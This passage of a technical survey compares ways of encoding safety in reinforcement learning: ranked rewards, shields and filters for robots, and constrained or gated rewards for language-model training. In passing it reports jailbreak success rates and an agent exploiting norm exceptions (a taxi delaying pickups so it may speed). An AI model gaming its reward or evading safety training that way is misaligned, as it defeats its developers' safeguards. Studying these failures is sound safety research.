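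$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(a^{N-i+1}\,\text{step}(\rho_i) + \tfrac{1}{N}\rho_i\Big), \qquad a > 2,\quad |\rho_i| \le \tfrac{a}{2}.$$

With three rules and *a* = 2.01, the rules are worth 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. A trajectory that satisfies only the first rule gets 8.12, and one that satisfies only the other two gets 6.05. The gap of 2.07 is larger than 2.01, the most the ρ terms can contribute, so the order always holds. At *a* = 2 the gap and the maximum would be equal, which is why *a* has to be greater than 2.

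Veer and colleagues' planner replaces each step with a steep but smooth curve so it can improve a trajectory by following gradients. The proof doesn't cover this version. A trajectory that only just satisfies a rule gets half of that rule's value, so one that barely avoids a collision could score below one that collides but comfortably satisfies the other two rules.

Veer and colleagues tested six rules in simulation, in this order: no collision, no crossing a solid line, no crossing a dashed line, alignment with the lane, a minimum speed and a maximum speed. A stationary car stood ahead in each test, and the same ranking led to four different manoeuvres:

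| Situation | Manoeuvre | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast to stop, gap in the next lane | Changes lane | Dashed line |
| Too fast to stop, no gap | Uses the shoulder | Solid line |
| Slow enough to stop, no gap | Stops | Minimum speed |
| Stationary car blocks only part of the lane | Steers round it within the lane | None |

The planner worked with known movements of the other vehicles. A reinforcement learning agent faces uncertain outcomes and maximises an average, which doesn't preserve the ranking, as with the HPRS episode score. Leaving the ρ terms aside, suppose one option satisfies only the collision rule and scores 8.12. A gamble scores 14.17 by satisfying all three rules, unless it ends in a crash that satisfies none and scores 0. The gamble has the higher average score as long as the crash risk is below 43%.

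The weights also grow quickly as priority levels are added. Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering local traffic rules would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. The top weight is about 4,300 with one level per group but about 10<sup>60</sup> with one level per rule, at which point rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic would erase the effect of the lower-priority rules.

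### Orders inferred from demonstrations

People who can't write down a ranking may still be able to show what they want. In the method of Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, the demonstrations supply the reward, but the user still supplies the order, as a graph with hard safety rules above soft ones. Each rule φ gets the weight

$$w(\varphi) = \text{number of rules} - \text{number of rules ranked above } \varphi .$$

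The same researchers removed this step in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022). Their algorithm scores every demonstration on every rule and in effect ranks the rules by average score, leaving rules with similar averages unranked relative to each other. Suppose two drivers score 0.8 and 0.6 on avoiding obstacles, 0.5 and 0.7 on keeping to the speed limit, and 0.1 and 0.2 on arriving quickly. The averages are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.15, so the weights are 3, 2 and 1. The 2021 method then converts these weights into shares of 67%, 24% and 9% and uses them in a weighted sum, so a rise of 0.27 in the speed-limit score makes up for a fall of 0.1 in the obstacle score.

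This procedure ranks rules by how well the demonstrators satisfied them, which may not match how much the demonstrators cared about each one. Drivers in a traffic jam easily stay below the speed limit but leave small gaps, so the algorithm would rank the speed limit above safe distance. Puranic and colleagues assume that the demonstrations accurately reflect the demonstrators' intentions.

In a test of the learned order, a simulated factory robot had to reach a goal among three obstacles. Half of the 30 demonstrations had failed. Agents trained with the resulting rewards succeeded in 79% of trials with one learning algorithm and 90% with another, compared with 81% and 93% for rewards designed by experts.

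In a further test, 146 people watched driving videos and ranked three rules according to how the driver behaved. The algorithm's orders differed from the participants' at 47.5% of positions on average, compared with 66.0% for random orders. Participants were describing what the driver had done, so the test could not show which order they wanted a car to follow.

### Priorities written in words

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward code from instructions. "Hierarchical" refers to the structure of the task. A high-level reward guides which subtask the agent chooses next and can depend on the previous subtask, while a low-level reward guides the agent's actions within the current one. In a simulated rescue task, the instructions were to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and to avoid hazardous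 zones while carrying supplies. An ordinary reward cannot express the first instruction if the state doesn't record what the agent delivered last.

The comparison method asked the same language model for a single reward based only on states and actions. The table gives the share of trained agents that followed each instruction as well as possible, counting only agents that completed the task:

| Instruction | Single reward | Two-level reward |
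|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finish one type of supply first | 13% | 77% |
| Rescue: avoid hazards while carrying | 63% | 77% |
| Household: alternate apples and eggs | 0% | 88% |
| Household: avoid a stool when handling eggs | 0% | 75% |
| Kitchen: chop ingredients in a set order | 10% | 93% |

The gain was smallest for the hazard rule, because the state already includes whether the agent is carrying something. In a study, 30 participants also rated the two kinds of agent about equally on hazard avoidance, but gave them very different ratings for finishing one type of supply first (4.76 against 2.42 out of 5).

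The instructions set the order of the subtasks but not the priority of safety over the goal. The method adds the generated rewards to the task reward, and the language model sets their size. Qian and colleagues then discard any reward if the agent trained with it falls below a threshold of task performance. In practice, completing the task comes first, because the method would reject a safety reward that made the agent give up a dangerous delivery.

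### Where the goal ranks among the norms

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies agents that follow norms with exceptions, such as a rule that a car may not drive on the pavement unless something blocks the road. An agent can exploit such exceptions. In one experiment, a simulated taxi was allowed to speed when it was running late with a passenger in the evening, so it waited until evening to pick its passenger up.

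Alcaraz compares three rankings. In each, ≻ means "ranks above", and "dodges" are acts against a norm after the agent itself has triggered the exception:

- Lex: fewest violations ≻ fewest dodges ≻ reward.
- Lex-C: fewest violations ≻ fewest dodges ≻ goals reached ≻ fewest acts against any norm, suspended or not ≻ reward.
- Lex-O: the same as Lex-C, but a dodge doesn't count if the agent triggered the exception on the way to another goal that it could reach legitimately.

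He applied them to six small decision problems with predictable outcomes:

| Problem | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road, no detour | Uses pavement | Uses pavement | Uses pavement | Uses pavement |
| Blocked road, detour | Uses pavement | Uses pavement | Takes detour | Takes detour |
| Home may buy extra power only if it runs short | Buys illegally | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |
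| Same, but sharing power with neighbours leaves it short | Buys illegally | Shares, doesn't buy | Shares, doesn't buy | Shares and buys |
| Tram may speed only when late | Delays, then speeds | Leaves on time | Leaves on time | Leaves on time |
| Same, with many passengers still arriving | Speeds illegally | Waits, keeps to limit | Waits, keeps to limit | Waits, keeps to limit |

Alcaraz designed both the six problems and the standard for correct behaviour. By that standard, the reward-only agent behaves correctly in one problem, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. The scores therefore show that the rankings implement his view of correct behaviour, but not that others would share it.

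In the third problem, putting violations first keeps the home from ever reaching its goal of buying power under any of the three rankings. In the first problem, the car uses the pavement under Lex-C because reaching the goal ranks above obeying a suspended norm. If that order were reversed, the car would stay where it is.

### Conflicting rules and changing orders

The basic version of Alcaraz's method counts every violation equally, so when norms conflict and the agent has to break some, it would choose one serious violation over two trivial ones. Alcaraz suggests giving each norm its own signal and ranking the norms, or giving them weights. Unlike a ranking, weights let many minor violations count for more than a major one.

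Some apparent conflicts disappear once it is clear which norm applies. In Alcaraz's taxi example, the law forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues for an exception to pick up passengers, and the police argue that the exception doesn't apply when there is a parking space nearby. The agent checks these arguments in each state during training, so stopping in the same street can be a violation on some days but not others.

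The ranking can also depend on the state. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib proposed such conditional preferences in a 2015 paper, which *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites. Rankings that are each sensible can combine into a policy that never reaches the goal. Suppose a hospital robot stands where a ward meets a storage area. A quiet, slow route to its goal starts in the storage area, and a crowded, fast one starts in the ward. In the ward, avoiding people ranks first, so the robot heads for the slow route. In the storage area, speed ranks first, so it turns back towards the fast route, and it keeps going back and forth between the two areas. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) computes a policy for each context separately, then combines them into one without such cycles. The paper tests this method in simulation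 and on a mobile robot.

### Which objective to train first

A ranking of objectives doesn't determine the order in which an agent should learn them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) first train on the task alone, then add the constraint terms once the policy has adapted well to its own value estimates. They store the reward both with and without the constraint terms for every step, so the agent can reuse its early experience in the second phase.

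On 15 simulated control tasks with a penalty for large actions, the curriculum made little difference when the penalty had no weight, and helped more as the weight increased. Agents trained on the full reward from the start often learned only to keep their actions small. In three of these tasks, resetting the neural networks between phases reduced performance substantially, while deleting the stored experience had little effect. The benefit therefore came mainly from what the networks had already learned about the task.

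This is not strong evidence for postponing safety. In Freitag and colleagues' mobile robot test, the constraint terms covered speed, smoothness and distance from a planned path. Collisions earned no goal reward but carried no penalty in either phase, because the team had found that penalising them mainly hindered exploration. They also cite an earlier three-stage curriculum that its developers found largely ineffective.

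When the corridor carries a 1% risk of collision, no fixed penalty could both keep the trained delivery robot out of the corridor and keep the robot moving while it learns. But if the robot first learns the task without a penalty and its random moves then become less frequent, adding a penalty of 500 makes the detour worth 2, the corridor 1 and standing still −10. The robot then switches to the detour, provided it still tries that route occasionally. However, 10,000 corridor trips in the first phase would cause about 100 collisions.

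Learning safety first, in a simulator or from recorded data, can prevent many of those collisions. But a safety reward alone teaches the robot little about deliveries, because standing still scores as well as any safe route. *SafeWork-R1* trains safety last and *LexiSafe* starts each round with it, but they differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show which order is better. A fair test would train the same agent in both orders, with the same final reward, and count violations in every phase.

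### Choices that remain value judgements

Censi and colleagues also simulated a collision that the car could not avoid. Two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and moved towards the car at 1 m/s as it travelled at 9.5 m/s. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike and minimised the speed of impact, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. From the numbers given, it would have been travelling at about 4 m/s on impact, faster than if it had swerved. The second ranking avoids blame but leads to a harder impact, and planning or training cannot determine whether that is right.

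When the order is learned from people, whoever selects those people makes this choice. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, starts from a default ranking of rule groups and swaps priorities until the ranking matches human preferences between recorded trajectories as closely as possible. A different group of annotators could produce a different ranking. Even Alcaraz's fourth problem depends on a judgement. He thinks the home that shares its power should be free to buy more, but recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees.

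Censi and colleagues regard every priority below human safety as open to discussion. They argue that the important questions of safety and liability belong in national or global regulations, written after an informed public debate, and that engineers should not decide them. Manufacturers could then settle the remaining priorities.

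## Penalties compared with blocking unsafe actions

As in the puddle floor example, an agent that learns only from penalties has to experience a violation, or a warning such as a distance penalty, before it can learn to avoid violations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the basic obstacle as learning which actions are catastrophic without trying them. To do this, the agent needs a model of the world, earlier data or outside help.

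Without safeguards, an agent can commit many violations during training. In a simulated driving task in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a standard algorithm spent roughly 50,000 training steps on the grass, while four methods that trained entirely inside a learned simulator spent none there. The standard algorithm's reward was not designed to minimise time on the grass, so a penalty might have lowered its count, but not to zero.

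*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives a formula for a similar case, in which an agent learns restraint because humans never reward a task in a certain situation. After *n* exposures, it still breaks the rule with probability

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+n},$$

where α and β describe its initial tendencies. With both equal to 1, the probability falls to 1% after 98 exposures but never reaches zero. A built-in prohibition causes no violations at all, but the agent can never learn that the prohibition was wrong.

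### How a shield works

A shield applies such a prohibition to individual actions. The agent proposes an action, and the shield allows it if it is safe and blocks or replaces it otherwise. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and chooses an action every half second. It needs 0.5 m to stop. At 1.2 m from the wall, driving on leaves 0.7 m, so the shield allows it. At 0.7 m, driving on would leave only 0.2 m, so the shield brakes, and the robot doesn't have to learn where the wall is by hitting it.

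*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes three common kinds of safety filter. Some simulate the robot's movements a short way ahead, some use a control barrier function, and some calculate in advance the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the robot out of this set.

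Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter keeps the agent safe throughout training, whatever actions the agent proposes. They also prove that the best policy in the filtered environment earns as much reward as the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on after training. In the two-route example, a perfect filter blocks the corridor however small the collision risk, so the robot only has to learn the detour. In Oh and colleagues' Safety Gymnasium tests, filtered agents had no safety violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

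The theorem applies only if there are states in which the agent can remain safe with certainty. If every action carries some risk, no perfect filter exists, and the designer has to choose an acceptable risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent on a grid could slip into lava. Shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% allowed only a few violations, and agents using them earned high rewards early in training. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

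### What a shield has to know

The lava shield calculated the risk of every action from a model of the grid before training began. The braking shield needs the robot's speed, its braking power and the distance to the wall. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop, so the shield intervenes too late. A faulty distance sensor causes the same problem.

Designers who lack a model can train the shield, but its safety then depends on the training data. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), most of the remaining failures came from regions where the safety policy had not been trained enough beforehand. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy alongside the task policy, so its shield may allow unsafe actions early in learning.

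A shield can also be too strict. *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2024) tested a fixed predictive shield in simulated rooms with up to eight pillars and eight L-shaped walls. The shield prevented every collision, while some agents without a shield collided up to 200 times in training. But in the harder rooms, agents using the fixed shield reached fewer goals than agents using any other method. The fixed shield needed a model of the robot's motion, but not of the rest of the world.

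### Following a path that leaves the safe area

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compared penalties with several shields on two simulated tasks. A vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the lane's centre while following a path that swung 2.5 m to each side. A drone had to stay under a 3 m ceiling while flying a loop that rose to 3.5 m. In both tasks, following the path exactly meant breaking the safety rule.

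PS2-RL first trains a backup policy to return quickly to a small region where a simple controller provably keeps the machine safe. At each step, a projection layer simulates the backup policy and picks the action closest to the agent's proposal that still lets the backup policy return to that region. The task policy then trains with this layer in place.

The penalty agents lost either 1 or 1,000 for each step outside the safe area. Other comparison methods included a multiplier with a cost limit of zero, and the barrier-based filter that Yang, Werner and colleagues presented in *CBF-RL* (2025). Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested each trained agent in 1,000 episodes:

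| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CBF-RL, filter on | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
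| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

PS2-RL with a learned backup was the most accurate of the fully safe methods on both position measures. But the larger penalty did better than the table's grouping might suggest. It was safe in all 10,000 lane episodes, and its worst violation on the drone task was 4 mm. It also kept the drone closer to its path than every shield except PS2-RL with a learned backup.

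The penalties were not well tuned. At the widest point of the lane task, a vehicle at the edge of the safe area is 0.7 m from its path, which lowers its reward by about 7.6 per step. Leaving the lane avoids most of that loss, so a penalty of 1 was too small to make staying inside the better choice. A penalty of 1,000 was more than 100 times what the vehicle could gain by leaving. Yun and colleagues tried no penalty in between, although they tested at least 12 combinations of settings for CBF-RL. A penalty of 10 or 50 might have kept the vehicle safe with a smaller error.

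PS2-RL also had information that the penalty agents lacked. Its guarantee requires an exact model of how the machine moves, or a simulator that can supply the same calculations. The comparison shows what designers can gain from such a model, but the table counts only violations after training, so it doesn't show how many violations each penalty agent committed while learning.

### Driving past a school

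Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, did count violations during training. An agent had to drive across a simulated city to a goal worth a reward of 1. Half of the episodes took place at school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. A larger map also had a military zone that was always off limits. On a smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move. Any violation ended the episode.

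The shield evaluates whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, because a single step can look safe and still leave the agent unable to stop. It learns the probability that each manoeuvre will end safely, multiplies the agent's probability of choosing that manoeuvre by this number, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the agent would choose two manoeuvres equally often, and they have 90% and 10% chances of ending safely, the shield makes it choose them 90% and 10% of the time. Dangerous choices therefore become rarer, but the shield does not always block them.

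Ascari and colleagues tried six penalties from 0.1 to 1.0. On the small map, the agent learned the task with every penalty, committing between 94 and 112 violations over 500,000 steps. On the large map, it ended with a return of zero and about 140 violations with every penalty. The same agent learned to reach the goal there without a penalty, so the penalty seems to have stopped it from learning. Early penalties may have made the agent too cautious to use the roads that lead to the goal, as on the grid with water in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*.

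The multiplier results support this explanation. With a cost limit of zero on the large map, the average return was 0.61 when the multiplier rose slowly, 0.41 and 0.20 at faster settings, and zero at the fastest. The slow version had time to learn the task but committed 817 violations, compared with 206 for the fastest. Ascari and colleagues tried 16 combinations of limit and speed and chose the one with the fewest violations among those that solved the task.

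In the final comparison, the shield that learned during training had 83% fewer violations than this multiplier method on the large map and 80% fewer on the small one. A version that learned its safety estimates beforehand had almost no violations on the large map and still learned the task on both maps.

Ascari and colleagues tested a reasonable range of penalty sizes, but did not try introducing the penalty later or rewarding progress towards the goal. The shield received correct safety rules and perfect sensor readings for the four neighbouring cells. The penalty agents saw only their own position and whether it was school time, so they had to learn where the pedestrians and the military zone were by committing violations. The shield that learned safety and the task together is a fairer comparison than the one trained earlier, which had already gathered safety data before it began to learn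 the task.

### Separate networks for safety and the task

With a penalty, the same policy has to learn both safety and the task. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *FAITH* that this makes the updates compete. Suppose that in one update the task reward would raise a robot's speed by 3 units and the penalty would lower it by 2. The combined update raises the speed by 1, so the robot becomes less safe. If the designer doubles the penalty's weight, the combined update lowers the speed by 1, and the robot gets worse at its task.

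FAITH trains a separate network as a filter. The task policy learns only from the task reward, and the filter changes its actions before the robot carries them out. When no safe action is left, a case that ordinary filters do not cover, the filter looks for the action with the least predicted harm.

On a simple braking task, FAITH had a 100% safety rate whenever safety was possible, and the highest return among the methods that achieved this. When a violation was unavoidable, an agent with a penalty weight of 100 did as little harm as FAITH. On a Safety Gym car task, FAITH was safe in every test episode, and every other method had violations. Zhang and colleagues then trained a simulated humanoid to walk without entering protected areas. FAITH raised its safety rate from 80.4% to 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. They left the penalty methods out of this test because those methods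 performed poorly on the humanoid.

FAITH does not remove the need to choose a penalty weight. Its filter learns by minimising

$$\lVert a_{\text{exec}} - a_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,[\,Q_h(s,a_{\text{exec}})+\delta\,]_+ ,$$

where *a*<sub>nom</sub> is the proposed action, *a*<sub>exec</sub> the corrected one, *Q<sub>h</sub>* the predicted harm and δ a safety margin. The plus sign means that only values above zero count. The weight λ balances safety against staying close to the proposal. On the braking task, cutting its maximum to a quarter reduced the safety rate from 100% to 0.01%, while doubling it left safety unchanged and slightly lowered the return. The designer still has to make the weight large enough, but erring on the high side costs little.

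FAITH has no formal safety guarantee, and it does not avoid violations during training because its filter learns partly from stored unsafe experience. Part of its advantage may come from how it collects data. Without the extra experience from a cautious backup policy, its safety rate on the braking task fell to 84%. The experiments therefore support the whole design more strongly than they support the argument about competing updates.

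### What happens without the shield

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a filter's guarantee covers only the corrected action. When Yun and colleagues switched off the projection layer in their best drone policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%, and the drone rose an average of 0.49 m above the ceiling. The loop it was meant to follow rose 0.5 m above the ceiling, and nothing in its reward discouraged it from following the whole loop.

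A drone that had trained without the shield was also safe in every episode when Yun and colleagues added it afterwards, but training with the shield reduced tracking errors by 41–45%. Training this way lets the agent learn which proposed actions lead to good results after correction. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise keeps the same filter during training and use, so that robots learn to avoid unnecessary corrections. Corrections can also move robots that learn from demonstrations into situations that the demonstrations barely covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this with demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths.

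### Shields that work with penalties

A shield on its own gives the agent no reason to propose safe actions. If a robot may approach a line at no more than 0.2 m/s, the shield reduces a proposed 1 m/s to 0.2 m/s, so proposing either speed leads to the same movement and reward. A penalty on the size of the correction, like the one Guerrier and colleagues tested, makes proposing 0.2 m/s the better choice. With a perfect shield, the penalty does not change the best behaviour, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the action the shield would have made it take.

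CBF-RL trains a robot with both a filter and a reward that discourages unsafe proposals, so that the robot can later work without the filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues report that a real humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Removing the filter avoids having to check every action, but it also gives up the filter's guarantee. Yun and colleagues kept the filter on when they tested CBF-RL, so their results don't show how safe its policies are without one.

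Dawood and colleagues instead use penalties to adjust the shield. A second agent, the supervisor, sets how strongly the shield avoids each obstacle and how closely it follows the task agent's proposals. The supervisor receives a large penalty if the robot collides or gets stuck. Otherwise, its penalty is the distance to the nearest obstacle multiplied by the squared size of the correction. The penalty for the same correction is therefore ten times as large at 2 m from an obstacle as at 0.2 m, which discourages the supervisor from interfering in open space.

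The task agent has no collision penalty and learns only to reach goals. Over a million training steps, this system had almost no collisions and reached more goals than the fixed shield in the harder rooms. But it replaced the fixed shield's hard distance limits with adjustable costs, so collisions became possible. Collisions increased when Dawood and colleagues also rewarded the supervisor for reaching goals and gave it the goal locations.

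## Combining safety and helpfulness rewards for language model answers

Developers usually have another model score a language model's answers for safety, because whether a text would help someone do harm can't be calculated the way a robot's shield calculates whether the robot can brake in time. They also score the answers for helpfulness, and the two scores conflict when a dangerous request has a useful answer.

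### Training on scored answers

A language model writes an answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, the reward model predicts that 73% of people prefer it. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some algorithms sample a group of answers to each prompt and favour those that score above the group's average. Training also penalises the language model for drifting far from its starting point because, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025)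 point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, maximising the learned reward alone can make answers worse.

### A multiplier on a harm cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the constrained approach to language models. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. From these labels the researchers trained a reward model *R* for helpfulness and a cost model *C*, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The language model then solves

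$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *d* sets how strict the limit is. Training adjusts a multiplier on the cost to meet this limit.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but that constraint is hard to train with, so they limited the average cost instead. Very safe answers can therefore offset harmful ones. With *d* = 0, one answer with a cost of 8 and four with a cost of −2 average zero and exactly meet the limit.

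Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. The share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models on *R* − ν*C* with seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations.

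A multiplier does not prove that the finished model meets its limit. Chittepu and colleagues therefore use a more cautious constraint during training,

$$\text{mean}(C) + K\,\text{sd}(C) \le \tau,$$

where *K* grows with the required confidence and τ is the limit. They then test the model on prompts held back from training, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. For example, with 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and a 10% chance of error, the bound is 0.10 above the measured average. At a limit of zero, a model with an average cost of −0.05 fails and one with −0.2 passes.

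In 30 trials with a 10% error allowance, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be only a 4% chance of this result. GPT-4 also compared the method's answers with Safe RLHF's on 100 prompts. For helpfulness, it preferred the method's answers on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. For harmlessness, it preferred the method's answers on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29. The safety guarantee covers the average cost, as the cost model measures it, on prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may weaken when users rephrase requests to evade detection.

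*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), another successor, extends the method to prompts with images and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier. Harm then has half of the total weight at λ = 1 and 90% at λ = 9, but the total stays fixed, so a large multiplier doesn't make the updates larger. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances helpfulness and harm while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's parameters.

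### A fixed penalty on the average cost

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed weight λ and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big).$$

*r* is the helpfulness reward, *c* is the harm score and *d* is the limit. The penalty applies only to any excess of the average harm score over the limit, which breaks the tie that occurs with ordinary fixed weights. In the two-route example with a limit of 0.05, it is best to take the corridor on exactly half of all trips for any λ above 40.

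Pandit and colleagues state that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least *R*<sub>max</sub>/ε, where rewards lie between −*R*<sub>max</sub> and *R*<sub>max</sub>. This minimum for λ should be twice as large. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a refusal has a reward of −1 and no cost, and the limit is zero. At λ = 1.25, the excess should be at most 0.8 according to the theorem. However, always giving the harmful answer scores 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which is higher than the −1 for refusing, and it exceeds the limit by 1. The bound holds as stated if rewards cannot be negative. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trial instead of using the bound.

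In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new model's win rate against Safe RLHF was 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. On 120 jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the new model gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. The new method's own cost model classified these answers, which may favour the model trained on it. Pandit and colleagues also changed the cost model, so the results don't isolate the effect of the fixed penalty.

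### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a gated reward that they used to train GPT-5. It is a plain product,

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

of a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1. A fully compliant answer has *s* = 1, a severe violation has *s* = 0, and a borderline, low-severity violation falls in between. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

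Multiplying the helpfulness score *h* by the safety score *s* gives a severely unsafe answer 0 however helpful it is, which adding the scores would not guarantee. But an answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6 scores 0.54 and beats a fully safe answer with *h* = 0.5. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the safety policy, yet this formula lets helpfulness make up for a minor violation. A product gives safety strict priority only when the safety score is either 0 or 1. Even then, a safe but unhelpful answer ties with a harmful one at 0, so it matters that a well-explained refusal earns some reward.

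The model also can't predict with certainty how the scorer will rate its answer. Suppose an ambitious answer has *h* = 0.9 and a probability *q* of scoring 0 for safety. Its expected reward is 0.9(1 − *q*), which is higher than a guaranteed 0.5 as long as *q* is below 44%. The product alone cannot make a dangerous answer score lower than a useless one. Subtracting a further 10 for each severe violation would do this and lower the 44% threshold to 3.7%.

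The gate nevertheless worked well in OpenAI's tests. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse unsafe requests and the other with the new method. They scored both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on others. On malicious prompts, its safe answers averaged more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal gets the lowest score, so much of the gain probably comes from better refusals.

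Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an older model that OpenAI had trained to refuse, but these two models also differ in many other ways. Even the matched experiment changed both the reward and the example answers used before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how a product compares with a sum or a multiplier.

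### Gating by the type of prompt

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, add a helpfulness reward only when the prompt is labelled benign. The model first reasons about whether the request is safe, then answers. Its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{for a harmful prompt},\\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r + R_h & \text{for a benign prompt}. \end{cases}$$

*V<sub>f</sub>* is 1 if the answer has the required format, and *V<sub>r</sub>* is 1 if it refuses. The weights *r<sub>f</sub>* and *r<sub>a</sub>* are fixed. *R<sub>h</sub>* is how many standard deviations the answer's helpfulness is above its group's average, or zero if the answer is below average or a refusal. If both weights are 1, a correctly formatted refusal of a harmful request earns 2 and compliance earns 1. On a benign prompt, a refusal earns 0 and an answer earns at least 1.

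*R<sub>h</sub>* requires a separate model to score helpfulness, while the safety part of the reward needs only a label for each prompt and a list of refusal phrases. However, the safety part does not check whether the answer is safe. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions, a harmless explanation of the legal risks receives no more reward than the instructions would, unless it contains a refusal phrase. The label also has to reflect the user's intent, which is hard to infer reliably for dual-use requests. In OpenAI's example, o3 answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

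The table shows AlphaAlign's effect on three small models. "Attack success" is the share of jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer, and CoCoNot tests whether a model answers harmless questions that resemble harmful ones:

| Model | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Attack success, PAIR | Harmless questions answered, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
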